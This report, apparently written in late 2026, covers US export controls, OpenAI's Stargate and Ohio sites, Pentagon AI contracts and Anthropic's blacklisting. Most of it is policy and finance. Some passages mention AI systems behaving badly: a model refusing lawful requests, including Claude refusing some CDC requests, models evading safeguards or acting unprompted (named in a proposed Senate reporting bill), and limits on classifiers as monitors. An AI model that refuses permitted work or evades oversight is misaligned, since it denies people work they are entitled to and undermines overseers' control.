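- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a license, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with headquarters in the United States.

BIS enforces the rule but did not write it. The BIS (2026) announcement credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which suggests the decision was made above the licensing office. The rule also formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights.

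Chip sellers and data center owners can realistically avoid these controls only by leaving the business. The controls threaten American frontier labs much less. Labs don't need an export license to install chips in the US, and BIS does not tell them what to train. Having a US headquarters can exempt them from the new five-country requirement, and the rule makes computing scarcer for their Chinese rivals. The rule would affect a lab mainly if it rented computers abroad from a provider that also had large Chinese customers.

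Officials have also applied export controls to an AI model. According to the Wilson Center, in June 2026 the administration limited foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos/Fable system after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. This went further than any chip rule because it restricted who could use a lab's own product, but it was temporary and applied to one system.

Export licensing suggests government control, mostly over the sale and use of chips abroad. The revocation, the Action Plan and the neutrality order leave the main decisions about models with the labs. The campaign against state laws would give the labs more freedom unless Congress adds federal rules.

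## Stargate, federal land and the Genesis Mission

Stargate is a private plan to build data centers for OpenAI. Trump announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, his first full day back in office, alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI, Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle and Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The companies planned to invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, would provide the initial equity. SoftBank would handle the financing and OpenAI the operations.

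Because a president announced it, Stargate is easy to mistake for a government program. Trump promised to help the companies get electricity, through emergency declarations if necessary. But he put no federal money into the venture, and the government received no shares, board seat or right to use the computers. In OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle*, the company calls the $500 billion, which is meant to pay for 10 gigawatts (GW) of capacity, a "commitment we announced at the White House." OpenAI would break no law by missing it. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.)

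The companies also picked the locations. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank reviewed over 300 proposals from more than 30 states before choosing five new sites in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Five new Stargate sites*. At most sites, a developer puts up the buildings, Oracle or SoftBank owns the computing hardware, and OpenAI uses the hardware and decides what to train on it.

### Progress by late 2026

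In September 2025 the partners had nearly 7 GW planned and expected to invest more than $400 billion over three years, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025). By April 2026 the plans had grown to seven sites and over 9 GW. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists them:

| Site | Builder | Planned GW | Hardware owner |
|---|---|---|---|
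| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | 1.2 | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | 2.0 | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | 2.2 | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy (SoftBank) | 1.2 | SoftBank |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | 1.3 | Oracle |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | 1.4 | Oracle |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | under 0.3 | SoftBank |

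Only the Abilene site was running. Epoch AI first put its capacity at 0.6 GW, then corrected that to 0.3 GW, about 3 percent of the planned Stargate total. Despite the president's sponsorship, OpenAI had also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW, and Microsoft took the adjacent 0.9 GW site.

Gas supply problems could delay Stargate's New Mexico campus by a year or two, according to an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis cited in ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026), a Russian trade report. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September, still projects that the campus will have computing capacity equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2028.

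The largest addition came on August 17, 2026, when OpenAI leased about 8 GW of capacity in Pike County, Ohio, from SB Energy for 20 years. OpenAI's announcement doesn't use the Stargate name, but the project's partners overlap with Stargate's. The campus brings OpenAI's planned capacity to more than 17 GW, not counting power for cooling at the Ohio site. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County* cites a New York Times report that the campus could cost as much as $500 billion, which would equal the whole original Stargate budget.

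Most of this planned spending has not happened yet. OpenAI will start paying for each part of the Ohio campus only when SB Energy completes it, and expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 (OpenAI, 2026). Unlike the seven earlier sites, the Ohio campus includes federal land.

### From Biden's land program to Trump's

Biden started the land program on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy departments to find sites they could lease to companies for frontier AI data centers. The companies would pay for everything, including new clean power. They would also have to secure their labs, buy a suitable share of American-made chips and work with the AI Safety Institute on testing models they developed or ran at the sites.

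Trump kept the idea of leasing federal land. In April 2025 the Department of Energy published a list of 16 possible sites, most of them national laboratories or nuclear weapons plants. But on July 23, the day the Action Plan came out, he revoked Biden's order, including its testing condition, and issued his own order on data center permits. That condition was probably the closest the land program came to giving officials influence over models.

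Trump's permitting order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power and projects with at least $500 million of committed investment. He told agencies to shorten environmental reviews and offer more land. He also told the Commerce Department to start an initiative to support these projects financially, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants and tax incentives. He could not appropriate money for it, but he had listed federal loan guarantees as an option more than three months before the debate over them began.

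The next day, the Department of Energy chose four sites for private developers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina (*DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*). Portsmouth in Ohio, the site that has progressed fastest, was not among them.

### What the government gets from each site

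Portsmouth is a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County. SB Energy plans to build, own and operate the campus there, and OpenAI will be the tenant. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) describes the arrangement as a public-private partnership that includes 10 GW of new power generation and $4.2 billion of power lines that SB Energy will pay for.

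The federal share of the land is smaller than that description suggests. In November 2025 the Department of Energy proposed to lease 189 acres, according to its *Lease of Real Property (Batch 1 Property) at Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant* (2025). SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* puts the data center complex on about 2,700 acres of adjacent private land. On those figures, less than 7 percent of the total is federal, though "Batch 1" suggests that more may follow. The first phase is on the federal land.

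It isn't clear whether the federal lease has been signed. The Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) stated in March that SB Energy "is leasing" the land. But in late August a department spokesman said it was still working to complete and sign the leases for Portsmouth and Paducah, according to Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026). OpenAI has signed its lease, which is with SB Energy, not the government.

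The department's announcements mention no rent and no computing reserved for federal use, though the department said in March that the data center "could have" dedicated support for research in fields such as fusion and national security. SB Energy has promised to help pay for the site's environmental cleanup, which would save the department money. The law behind the lease, known as the Hall Amendment, lets the department charge less than market rent and limits the first term to ten years, with an option to renew. OpenAI's lease is twice as long, so the renewal terms could matter a good deal.

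Local officials have been more open about what they would receive. Pike County would exempt each building from property tax for 15 years in return for about $5.4 million per building per year (Pike County, 2026). For 17 buildings, those payments would total $1.38 billion over 15 years, and another $120 million due early would bring the total to $1.5 billion. The county commissioners approved these nonbinding terms on November 18, hours after negotiators finished them (Salley, 2026).

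The other federal sites are further behind:

- **Paducah.** The department chose the investment company Brookfield to develop and run a 1.8 GW campus, and NextEra Energy to build its power supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the investment at more than $100 billion, all private. It gives no lease terms and names no AI lab as tenant.
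- **Savannah River.** The National Nuclear Security Administration picked Amentum, an engineering contractor, to negotiate a phased lease for a 1 GW data center. NNSA (2026) cautioned that this was not a final lease award.
- **Idaho.** The department offered an initial operating lease of ten years or more and expected to contribute no direct funding. Applicants could discuss providing computing resources, according to Holland & Knight (2025), which makes this the one site where a government share of the machines was openly a subject for negotiation.
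- **Oak Ridge.** Companies sent in proposals, and the department turned them down for now to concentrate on Ohio and Kentucky.

The government's known return is mostly cleanup money, jobs and new power plants. As the landlord, the department could ask for much more, but there is no public sign that it has.

### The Genesis Mission

The government does get computing from the Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered the Energy Department to set up on November 24, 2025. The program is meant to speed up science by combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, decades of federal research data and AI models from companies. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, and 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to demonstrate a working system on at least one of them.

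In December 2025 the department announced memorandums of understanding with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Meta was the only one of the five main frontier labs that didn't sign. Such a memorandum records an intention to work together and doesn't oblige a lab to supply anything. It doesn't protect a lab either, as Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products ten weeks after the company signed.

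The hardware deals are more concrete. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a $1 billion partnership with the chipmaker AMD for two supercomputers at Oak Ridge. The department hosts the machines, the companies supply them and pay the capital costs, and the two sides share the computing time. Nvidia and Oracle agreed to build a system with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. In these deals the government gets computing capacity, and part of what it offers in return is hard for companies to buy elsewhere, such as sites with power and the laboratories' scientific expertise.

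Officials have binding authority within the Genesis Mission. Trump told the energy secretary to set rules on security, access to data and ownership of discoveries, and companies must accept them to take part. The rules don't apply to models that a company trains in its own data centers. If OpenAI left the program, it would lose some scientific data and prestige, and the national laboratories would lose a good supplier but still have several others.

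### The argument over a federal backstop

By late 2025 OpenAI had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and annualized revenue of around $20 billion. On November 5, at a Wall Street Journal conference, its finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing behind data centers. Taxpayers would repay lenders if the borrower could not, so lenders would accept lower interest rates and finance a larger share of each project.

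The reaction was hostile, and Friar wrote within hours that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, posted that "there will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that the country had at least five major frontier model companies and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that the administration wanted to make permits and power easier to get. Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers.

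That denial was narrower than it sounded. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for US chip factories. On October 27, the company had also asked the White House to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip manufacturing to AI data centers and servers. Like a loan guarantee, the credit would move part of the cost to the public.

OpenAI did get a backstop from Nvidia in August 2026. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026) describes the terms. If OpenAI stops paying rent in Ohio or becomes insolvent, SB Energy looks for another tenant or sells the property, and Nvidia covers any gap between what SB Energy recovers and a guaranteed minimum. If the minimum for one part of the campus were $10 billion and a new tenant were worth only $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia for any payments,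 although it might not be able to if it were bankrupt. The guarantee covers the first 4.25 GW and is capped at $105 billion. Nvidia may also extend its support to the rest of the campus, and it is buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy (Deutscher, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, 2026).

The published terms of the Ohio deal include no federal loan or guarantee. Federal financial help has gone to the power supply instead. In November 2025 the Energy Department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island, whose electricity Microsoft has agreed to buy. In Ohio, Japan is to provide $33.3 billion for gas plants, as part of the $550 billion it promised to invest in the United States under a trade deal. Trump chooses which projects receive that money. The $33.3 billion is the largest sum under government direction at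 Portsmouth, and OpenAI will need the gas plants once the campus outgrows its first 800 megawatts.

The government could still rescue the AI industry without having agreed to do so in advance. On November 24, 2025, less than three weeks after ruling out a bailout, Sacks noted a report that AI investment accounted for half of US economic growth and wrote that "a reversal would risk recession." He was not offering to guarantee debts, but lenders may reasonably suspect that a government worried about recession would step in if the whole industry got into trouble at once.

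### Public and private money

In October 2026 Fortune reported the four largest cloud and internet companies' capital spending plans for the year. Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion:

220 + 205 + 170 + 145 = $740 billion.

In December 2025 the Energy Department announced $320 million of investments for the Genesis Mission. That is 0.04 percent of the $740 billion the four companies spend in a year. Adding the entire $1 billion AMD partnership, much of which is private money, raises the share to 0.18 percent.

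The comparison is rough because Amazon's total includes warehouses, two of the four figures are upper limits, and the intelligence agencies don't publish what they spend on computing. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap. To match a tenth of the companies' spending, the government would have to spend $74 billion, more than the Energy Department's annual budget.

Federal agencies therefore rent much of their advanced computing from the industry. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $50 billion in data centers for government customers, over 150 times the Genesis awards. To build a federal frontier lab, the government would first need Congress to appropriate far more than it has ever spent on AI.

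### Does the help give Washington leverage?

A government could control a data center it doesn't own by withholding a permit, ending a lease or attaching conditions to a rescue, and a lab with billions of dollars at stake might obey. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* makes this argument about federal land. Starting in March 2026, the Interior Department paid four groups of offshore wind developers about $2.7 billion to give up nine federal leases. Seven states have sued, arguing that the department had no authority to pay. The law includes a formula for compensating wind developers if the government cancels a lease, but data center developers on Energy Department land have no such formula.

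A buyout is a weak threat, though, because the company gets paid. A stop-work order is more worrying for a data center owner. In 2025 the same department halted work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island, when it was about 80 percent complete, and the developer lost a month before a judge let it continue. A similar order in Pike County could hold up a building full of chips that lose value every month.

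The federal government controls only some of the permits that data centers need. The Army Corps of Engineers leads the federal review of the Ohio campus under FAST-41, a fast-track process that coordinates agencies' schedules without waiving environmental law. But Ohio's environmental agency found the project's water-quality application incomplete in July, and a state board must approve the gas plants and the main power line. Texas officials paused approvals of gas plants for data centers for two months in the fall of 2026, then on November 19 permitted 2.6 GW for OpenAI's Shackelford County campus. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on another pause, according to *Texas Clears the Way* (Thomas, 2026). Trump can't issue state permits himself, but in September he told reporters that communities should oppose data centers only if they want to "end up being backwards and poor," according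 to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

The best evidence that federal pressure has changed what companies do concerns electricity bills. Trump asked technology companies to commit to generating their own power, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. The Energy Department presents the Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina projects as consistent with his Ratepayer Protection Pledge. It's hard to know how much Trump changed their plans, because companies already had good reason to build their own plants instead of waiting years for a grid connection. There is no comparable evidence that a lab has trained, delayed or altered a model to protect a lease or a permit.

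The government's leverage over OpenAI may grow. The Ohio campus accounts for nearly half of OpenAI's planned capacity. Its first phase is on federal land, and its later phases depend on power plants that Japan would pay for under an agreement with Trump. By the early 2030s, a quarrel with a president could be very expensive for OpenAI. A bailout would give officials even more power, as it did in 2009, when the government rescued General Motors and forced out its chief executive.

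For now, OpenAI has other sites, and the government has promised the company little that it could later withdraw. Stargate and the federal sites point to lab autonomy with government help. The Genesis Mission is a modest step toward fusion between the government and the labs, and it is limited to science.

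## Pentagon contracts with the frontier labs

On July 14, 2025, nine days before the Action Plan came out, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Meta was the only one of the five main frontier labs without a contract. The four labs were to help the military build agentic workflows for combat, intelligence and office work. In these workflows, a model carries out a series of tasks with little supervision.

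Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million and a term of two years, according to *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025). A ceiling is the most the government can spend under a contract. The Pentagon pays only for the work it orders, so a lab might receive $5 million or the full amount. The Pentagon does not appear to have published what it ordered from each lab.

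Even the full amount would be small for the largest labs. Spread over two years, it is $100 million a year, or 0.5 percent of OpenAI's revenue of roughly $20 billion a year in late 2025. Google's parent, Alphabet, plans to spend up to 2,000 times that $100 million on capital projects in 2026. Anthropic and xAI had much lower revenue than OpenAI, so the contracts could have mattered more to them.

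### From an office chatbot to classified networks

The military's use of the models spread faster than these sums suggest. The newsletter Memorandum reports that by December 2025 the Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil, a chatbot platform for its whole workforce, with Google as the first supplier. Over 1.3 million people used it in five months and entered tens of millions of prompts, according to *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, a press release from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department).

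Even 90 million prompts would be about 70 per person, or roughly three a week, which is lighter use than the total suggests. The department also counted hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the platform, but one official complained that they couldn't build agents there or connect the platform to an email inbox. The official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced what took four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then GenAI.mil also offered versions of ChatGPT and Grok tuned for the military, though it isn't clear what the tuning changed.

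GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. Much of the military's intelligence analysis and operational planning happens on classified networks, and Anthropic's models were the first frontier models on those networks. In February 2026 xAI and then OpenAI reached agreements for classified networks, and Google followed in late April. On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia and Reflection. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the Pentagon's labels for networks that hold secret and more sensitive data.

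Only three of the eight companies are main frontier labs or their owners. Most of the rest are better known for cloud services or chips. Reflection is a startup. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that it had not publicly released a model and asked Hegseth how the Pentagon had chosen it.

### What "lawful use" allows

The May agreements allow "lawful operational use," a version of the term Hegseth had demanded in January. Such a clause lets the military use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's usual policy forbids. OpenAI, xAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to such terms. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was the only AI lab to refuse, and the Pentagon blacklisted it.

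The clause matters most where the law is permissive. Warren noted that no US law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons, and the department regularly buys commercial data that includes personal information about Americans. The main rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026) that a commander may be able to meet that standard by deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

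Hegseth can rewrite the directive, and NSPM-11 told him to update it. A lab that accepts any lawful use therefore agrees, in part, to rules that its customer writes.

### The limits OpenAI and Google kept

OpenAI published parts of its contract on February 28, 2026, and announced additions on March 2. Google has not published its contract, so its terms are known through press reports, starting with one from The Information. Reuters quoted some of the reported language, and the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* quotes the permitted use.

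| Term | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data; Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement | The model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight and control |
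| Autonomous weapons | The model may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | The model "should not be used for" them, including target selection, without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Safety filters | OpenAI runs them and keeps "full discretion" | Google must help adjust them at the government's request |
| Power to object | OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it | No right to control or veto lawful operational decisions |

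OpenAI has the stricter terms, but its weapons clause prohibits only what law or policy already prohibits. If the Pentagon stopped requiring human control, the clause might stop requiring it too. OpenAI responds in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today." The published contract language is less clear. Its sentence about testing weapons cites a directive dated January 25, 2023, but its sentence about directing weapons refers only to "Department policy," without a date.

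OpenAI also argues that its model can't be used for fully autonomous weapons because it supplies the model through the cloud and doesn't install it on drones or other devices. That is a reasonable point about weapons that have to work without a connection, but officers could still ask a cloud model to suggest targets for a person to approve. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) reports that language models are already among the tools in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for command and targeting.

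The surveillance terms improved after a public backlash. The Decoder reported that users backing Anthropic pushed its Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of the App Store. Days after signing, OpenAI and the Pentagon added the language on purchased data. But the ban covers "deliberate" tracking, so it may not cover data on Americans that the military collects while looking for someone else. Warren asked Hegseth whether the contracts allow this.

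Google's limits are weaker still. The phrase "should not" expresses an intention, and the contract reportedly gives Google no veto. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, calling it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions." A Google spokesperson said the company remained committed to the principle that AI should not be used for these purposes without human oversight.

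Google can still turn down work. In February, according to Tom's Hardware, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. It is much easier for a lab to decline a project than to police one after handing over the model.

### Who can enforce the limits

A lab can enforce a limit only if it notices when someone crosses it. On a classified network, only employees with security clearances can check. OpenAI plans to involve cleared engineers and safety researchers and to run classifiers, which are programs that flag or block forbidden requests. But a classifier checks what passes through the model, and that may include nothing about the operation behind a request. If an analyst asks a model to match 10,000 phone locations against a list of addresses, the request could look the same whether the phones belong to foreign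 soldiers or to protesters in Ohio.

A lab that did notice a questionable use would have to argue that it was unlawful or broke the contract. Government lawyers might already have approved the use. The lab couldn't take secret evidence to the press, and would find it hard to put that evidence before a court.

OpenAI's strongest remedies are to change its filters or end the contract, but NSPM-11 may have weakened both. It bars companies from disabling or modifying AI systems without the government's approval, and the rule also covers any ability to "prevent use of" them, in the wording quoted by Fudan University. If OpenAI updated a classifier to block more requests, officials could call that a material modification. OpenAI signed its contract more than three months before NSPM-11, and it isn't clear whether the contract or NSPM-11 would prevail.

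Congress couldn't settle the question either, because the Pentagon had not given it the contracts. Warren asked for all eight in July. She also asked whether OpenAI's February language was still in force and whether every company had the same terms. Unless the full contracts are stronger than the published and reported parts, the Pentagon is the main enforcer of the limits on its own use of AI. OpenAI has some technical means of checking compliance, while Google has agreed to help loosen or otherwise adjust its safeguards when the government asks.

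### Military use and the development of models

These clauses govern how the military uses a model and have much less effect on how a lab makes one. Google's duty to adjust its filters applies after it has trained the model. Military tuning may change the model itself, but a lab can tune a separate copy, as it could under the neutrality order.

Nothing in the published terms lets the Pentagon choose what OpenAI trains next or delay a release. OpenAI has also declined to supply models without safety training. If the Pentagon dislikes a new version of ChatGPT, it can use Grok instead, but it can't stop OpenAI from selling the new version to other customers.

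The contracts would give the Pentagon more control over AI if the labs began designing their base models around military requirements. There is no public evidence that they have, and the 2025 contracts are too small to fund that work.

### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress has mostly made rules for the Pentagon rather than the labs. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, passed in December 2025, gave the department until June 2027 to finish its standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Labs release new frontier models many times a year, so the military could replace a model before anyone had assessed it. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that a system with fewer than 500 users a year doesn't count as major, which could exempt some of the most powerful and sensitive systems.

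Under the same act, the department must notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 for a weapon. It must also write security standards for AI, covering risks such as insider threats and tampering, and apply them to contractors through its purchasing rules. These standards could change how a lab protects its models, though the department has to weigh them against how much they would slow AI development.

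On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the fiscal 2027 bill that would go further on weapons by writing the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. Operators would need a way to intervene or shut an autonomous weapon down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's testing office would check these systems, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

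The committee also wants a central record of AI failures and near misses, and a ban similar to the one in Biden's 2024 framework on using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Its text is less specific about domestic surveillance than several Democratic proposals. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would give the department a year to update its autonomous weapons policy and would require procedures to identify the people responsible for each use of force.

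None of this was law by early December 2026. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill on July 14 because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). Eight days later the House passed its own version 216 to 212, under a rule that tied it to a disputed voter ID measure (Lee, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, 2026). On December 3 lawmakers were still considering additions to the defense bill (The Washington Sun, *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, 2026).

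A separate Senate bill from October 2026 would look much more closely at the labs themselves. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. The main requirements, as set out by Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, are:

- A company would describe its security practices and disclose who has access to its models' weights and training.
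- It would report suspected security incidents, and past cases in which a model evaded safeguards or acted on its own without a prompt.
- It would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior.
- It would certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete.

The reported provisions resemble the reporting duty that Biden created in 2023 and Trump abolished, but they would apply only to large Pentagon suppliers. A lab could avoid them by selling less to the military. If the threshold is based on a contract's maximum value, a $200 million contract would qualify even if the Pentagon had ordered very little. The provisions would give officials information about a lab's development work but no power to stop a training run or a release.

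### What each side would lose

The Pentagon has already replaced a major supplier, Anthropic. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model" before its break with the company, and called this a mistake. On September 10, a little over six months after the break, he said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Maven had moved months earlier.

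Michael has an obvious interest in calling the change a success. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But two of the reports they cite for the military's difficulties date from March, so Michael's account is better evidence of the situation in September. He also said that Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT models to Anthropic's and found Grok faster than both.

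With several suppliers, the military can do without any one of them, which weakens each lab's bargaining position. Warren cited a report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its objections to the lawful-use standard. The labs would have far more leverage if they all refused the same clause, but after Anthropic refused, its main rivals signed.

The labs don't seem to need the Pentagon's money, since losing $100 million a year would barely affect OpenAI or Google. They may worry more about what the government would do to a company that refuses its terms. Fortune described the argument that rejecting the lawful-use language could bring "significant legal and business risks." Accepting it can also hurt a company, as OpenAI learned from its users' reaction. Employee protests led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018, but when its staff objected in 2026, the company told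 them that it "proudly" works with the military.

The contracts suggest that the labs decide for themselves how to develop and release models, while officials are gaining control over how the military uses them. This does not amount to a fusion of the labs and the state, because the Pentagon can replace any single lab and the largest labs can do without its money.

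## The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

Anthropic was the only frontier lab to refuse the Pentagon's lawful-use clause. Its refusal led to two lawsuits, which have produced the most detailed public account of how the government treats a lab that turns it down.

Much of that account comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. The two sides agree on most of the history. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a line of Anthropic models for national security work. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With both limits in place, the Pentagon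 gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top secret facility clearance.

### From negotiation to blacklist

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From early December to early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering. The emails stayed polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

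Both sides were less restrained in public. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars." Amodei published an essay in January calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February.

Hegseth and Amodei met on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He added that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot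 in good conscience" agree.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that relied on it, such as the Pentagon, six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company.

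The Pentagon prepared the paperwork afterward. Michael wrote a four-page justification dated Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day. On the morning of March 4, the day Anthropic received its notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Either the Pentagon was about to sign a contract with a company it considered an unacceptable security threat, or Michael thought the threat was less serious than he had written two days earlier.

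### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that publicly accountable officials should decide how the military uses AI. Voters elect the president, the Senate confirms the defense secretary, and both answer to Congress and the courts for how the military behaves, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. A supplier that can forbid a lawful military use takes a policy decision away from the people responsible for it, which is a problem even if the supplier's policy is wise. If surveillance law is out of date, as Anthropic believes, Congress can change it.

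AI also gives a supplier more influence than other military products do. A lab can train a model to refuse certain tasks, which a missile manufacturer can't do with a missile, and the buyer may not find out until the middle of an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's decision in the Pentagon's favor, called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Michael testified that Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call it in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the two limits, an arrangement no commander would want to depend on.

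The Pentagon also worried that Anthropic might set new limits in the future. Labs replace their models every few months, and the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government argued that canceling Anthropic's own contract would not have been enough, because Claude could still reach military systems through other contractors' products.

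Anthropic's argument was mostly about what its product could safely do. Amodei told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address." A model can combine a person's purchases, movements and messages, each of which the government may have obtained legally, into a detailed record of that person's life. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

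The undisputed technical evidence also favors Anthropic. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version reaches military systems only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers have tested it. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, and it had no technical means of enforcing them.

The incidents the government cited are less alarming than they sound. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In another incident, an Anthropic executive talking to a software vendor questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

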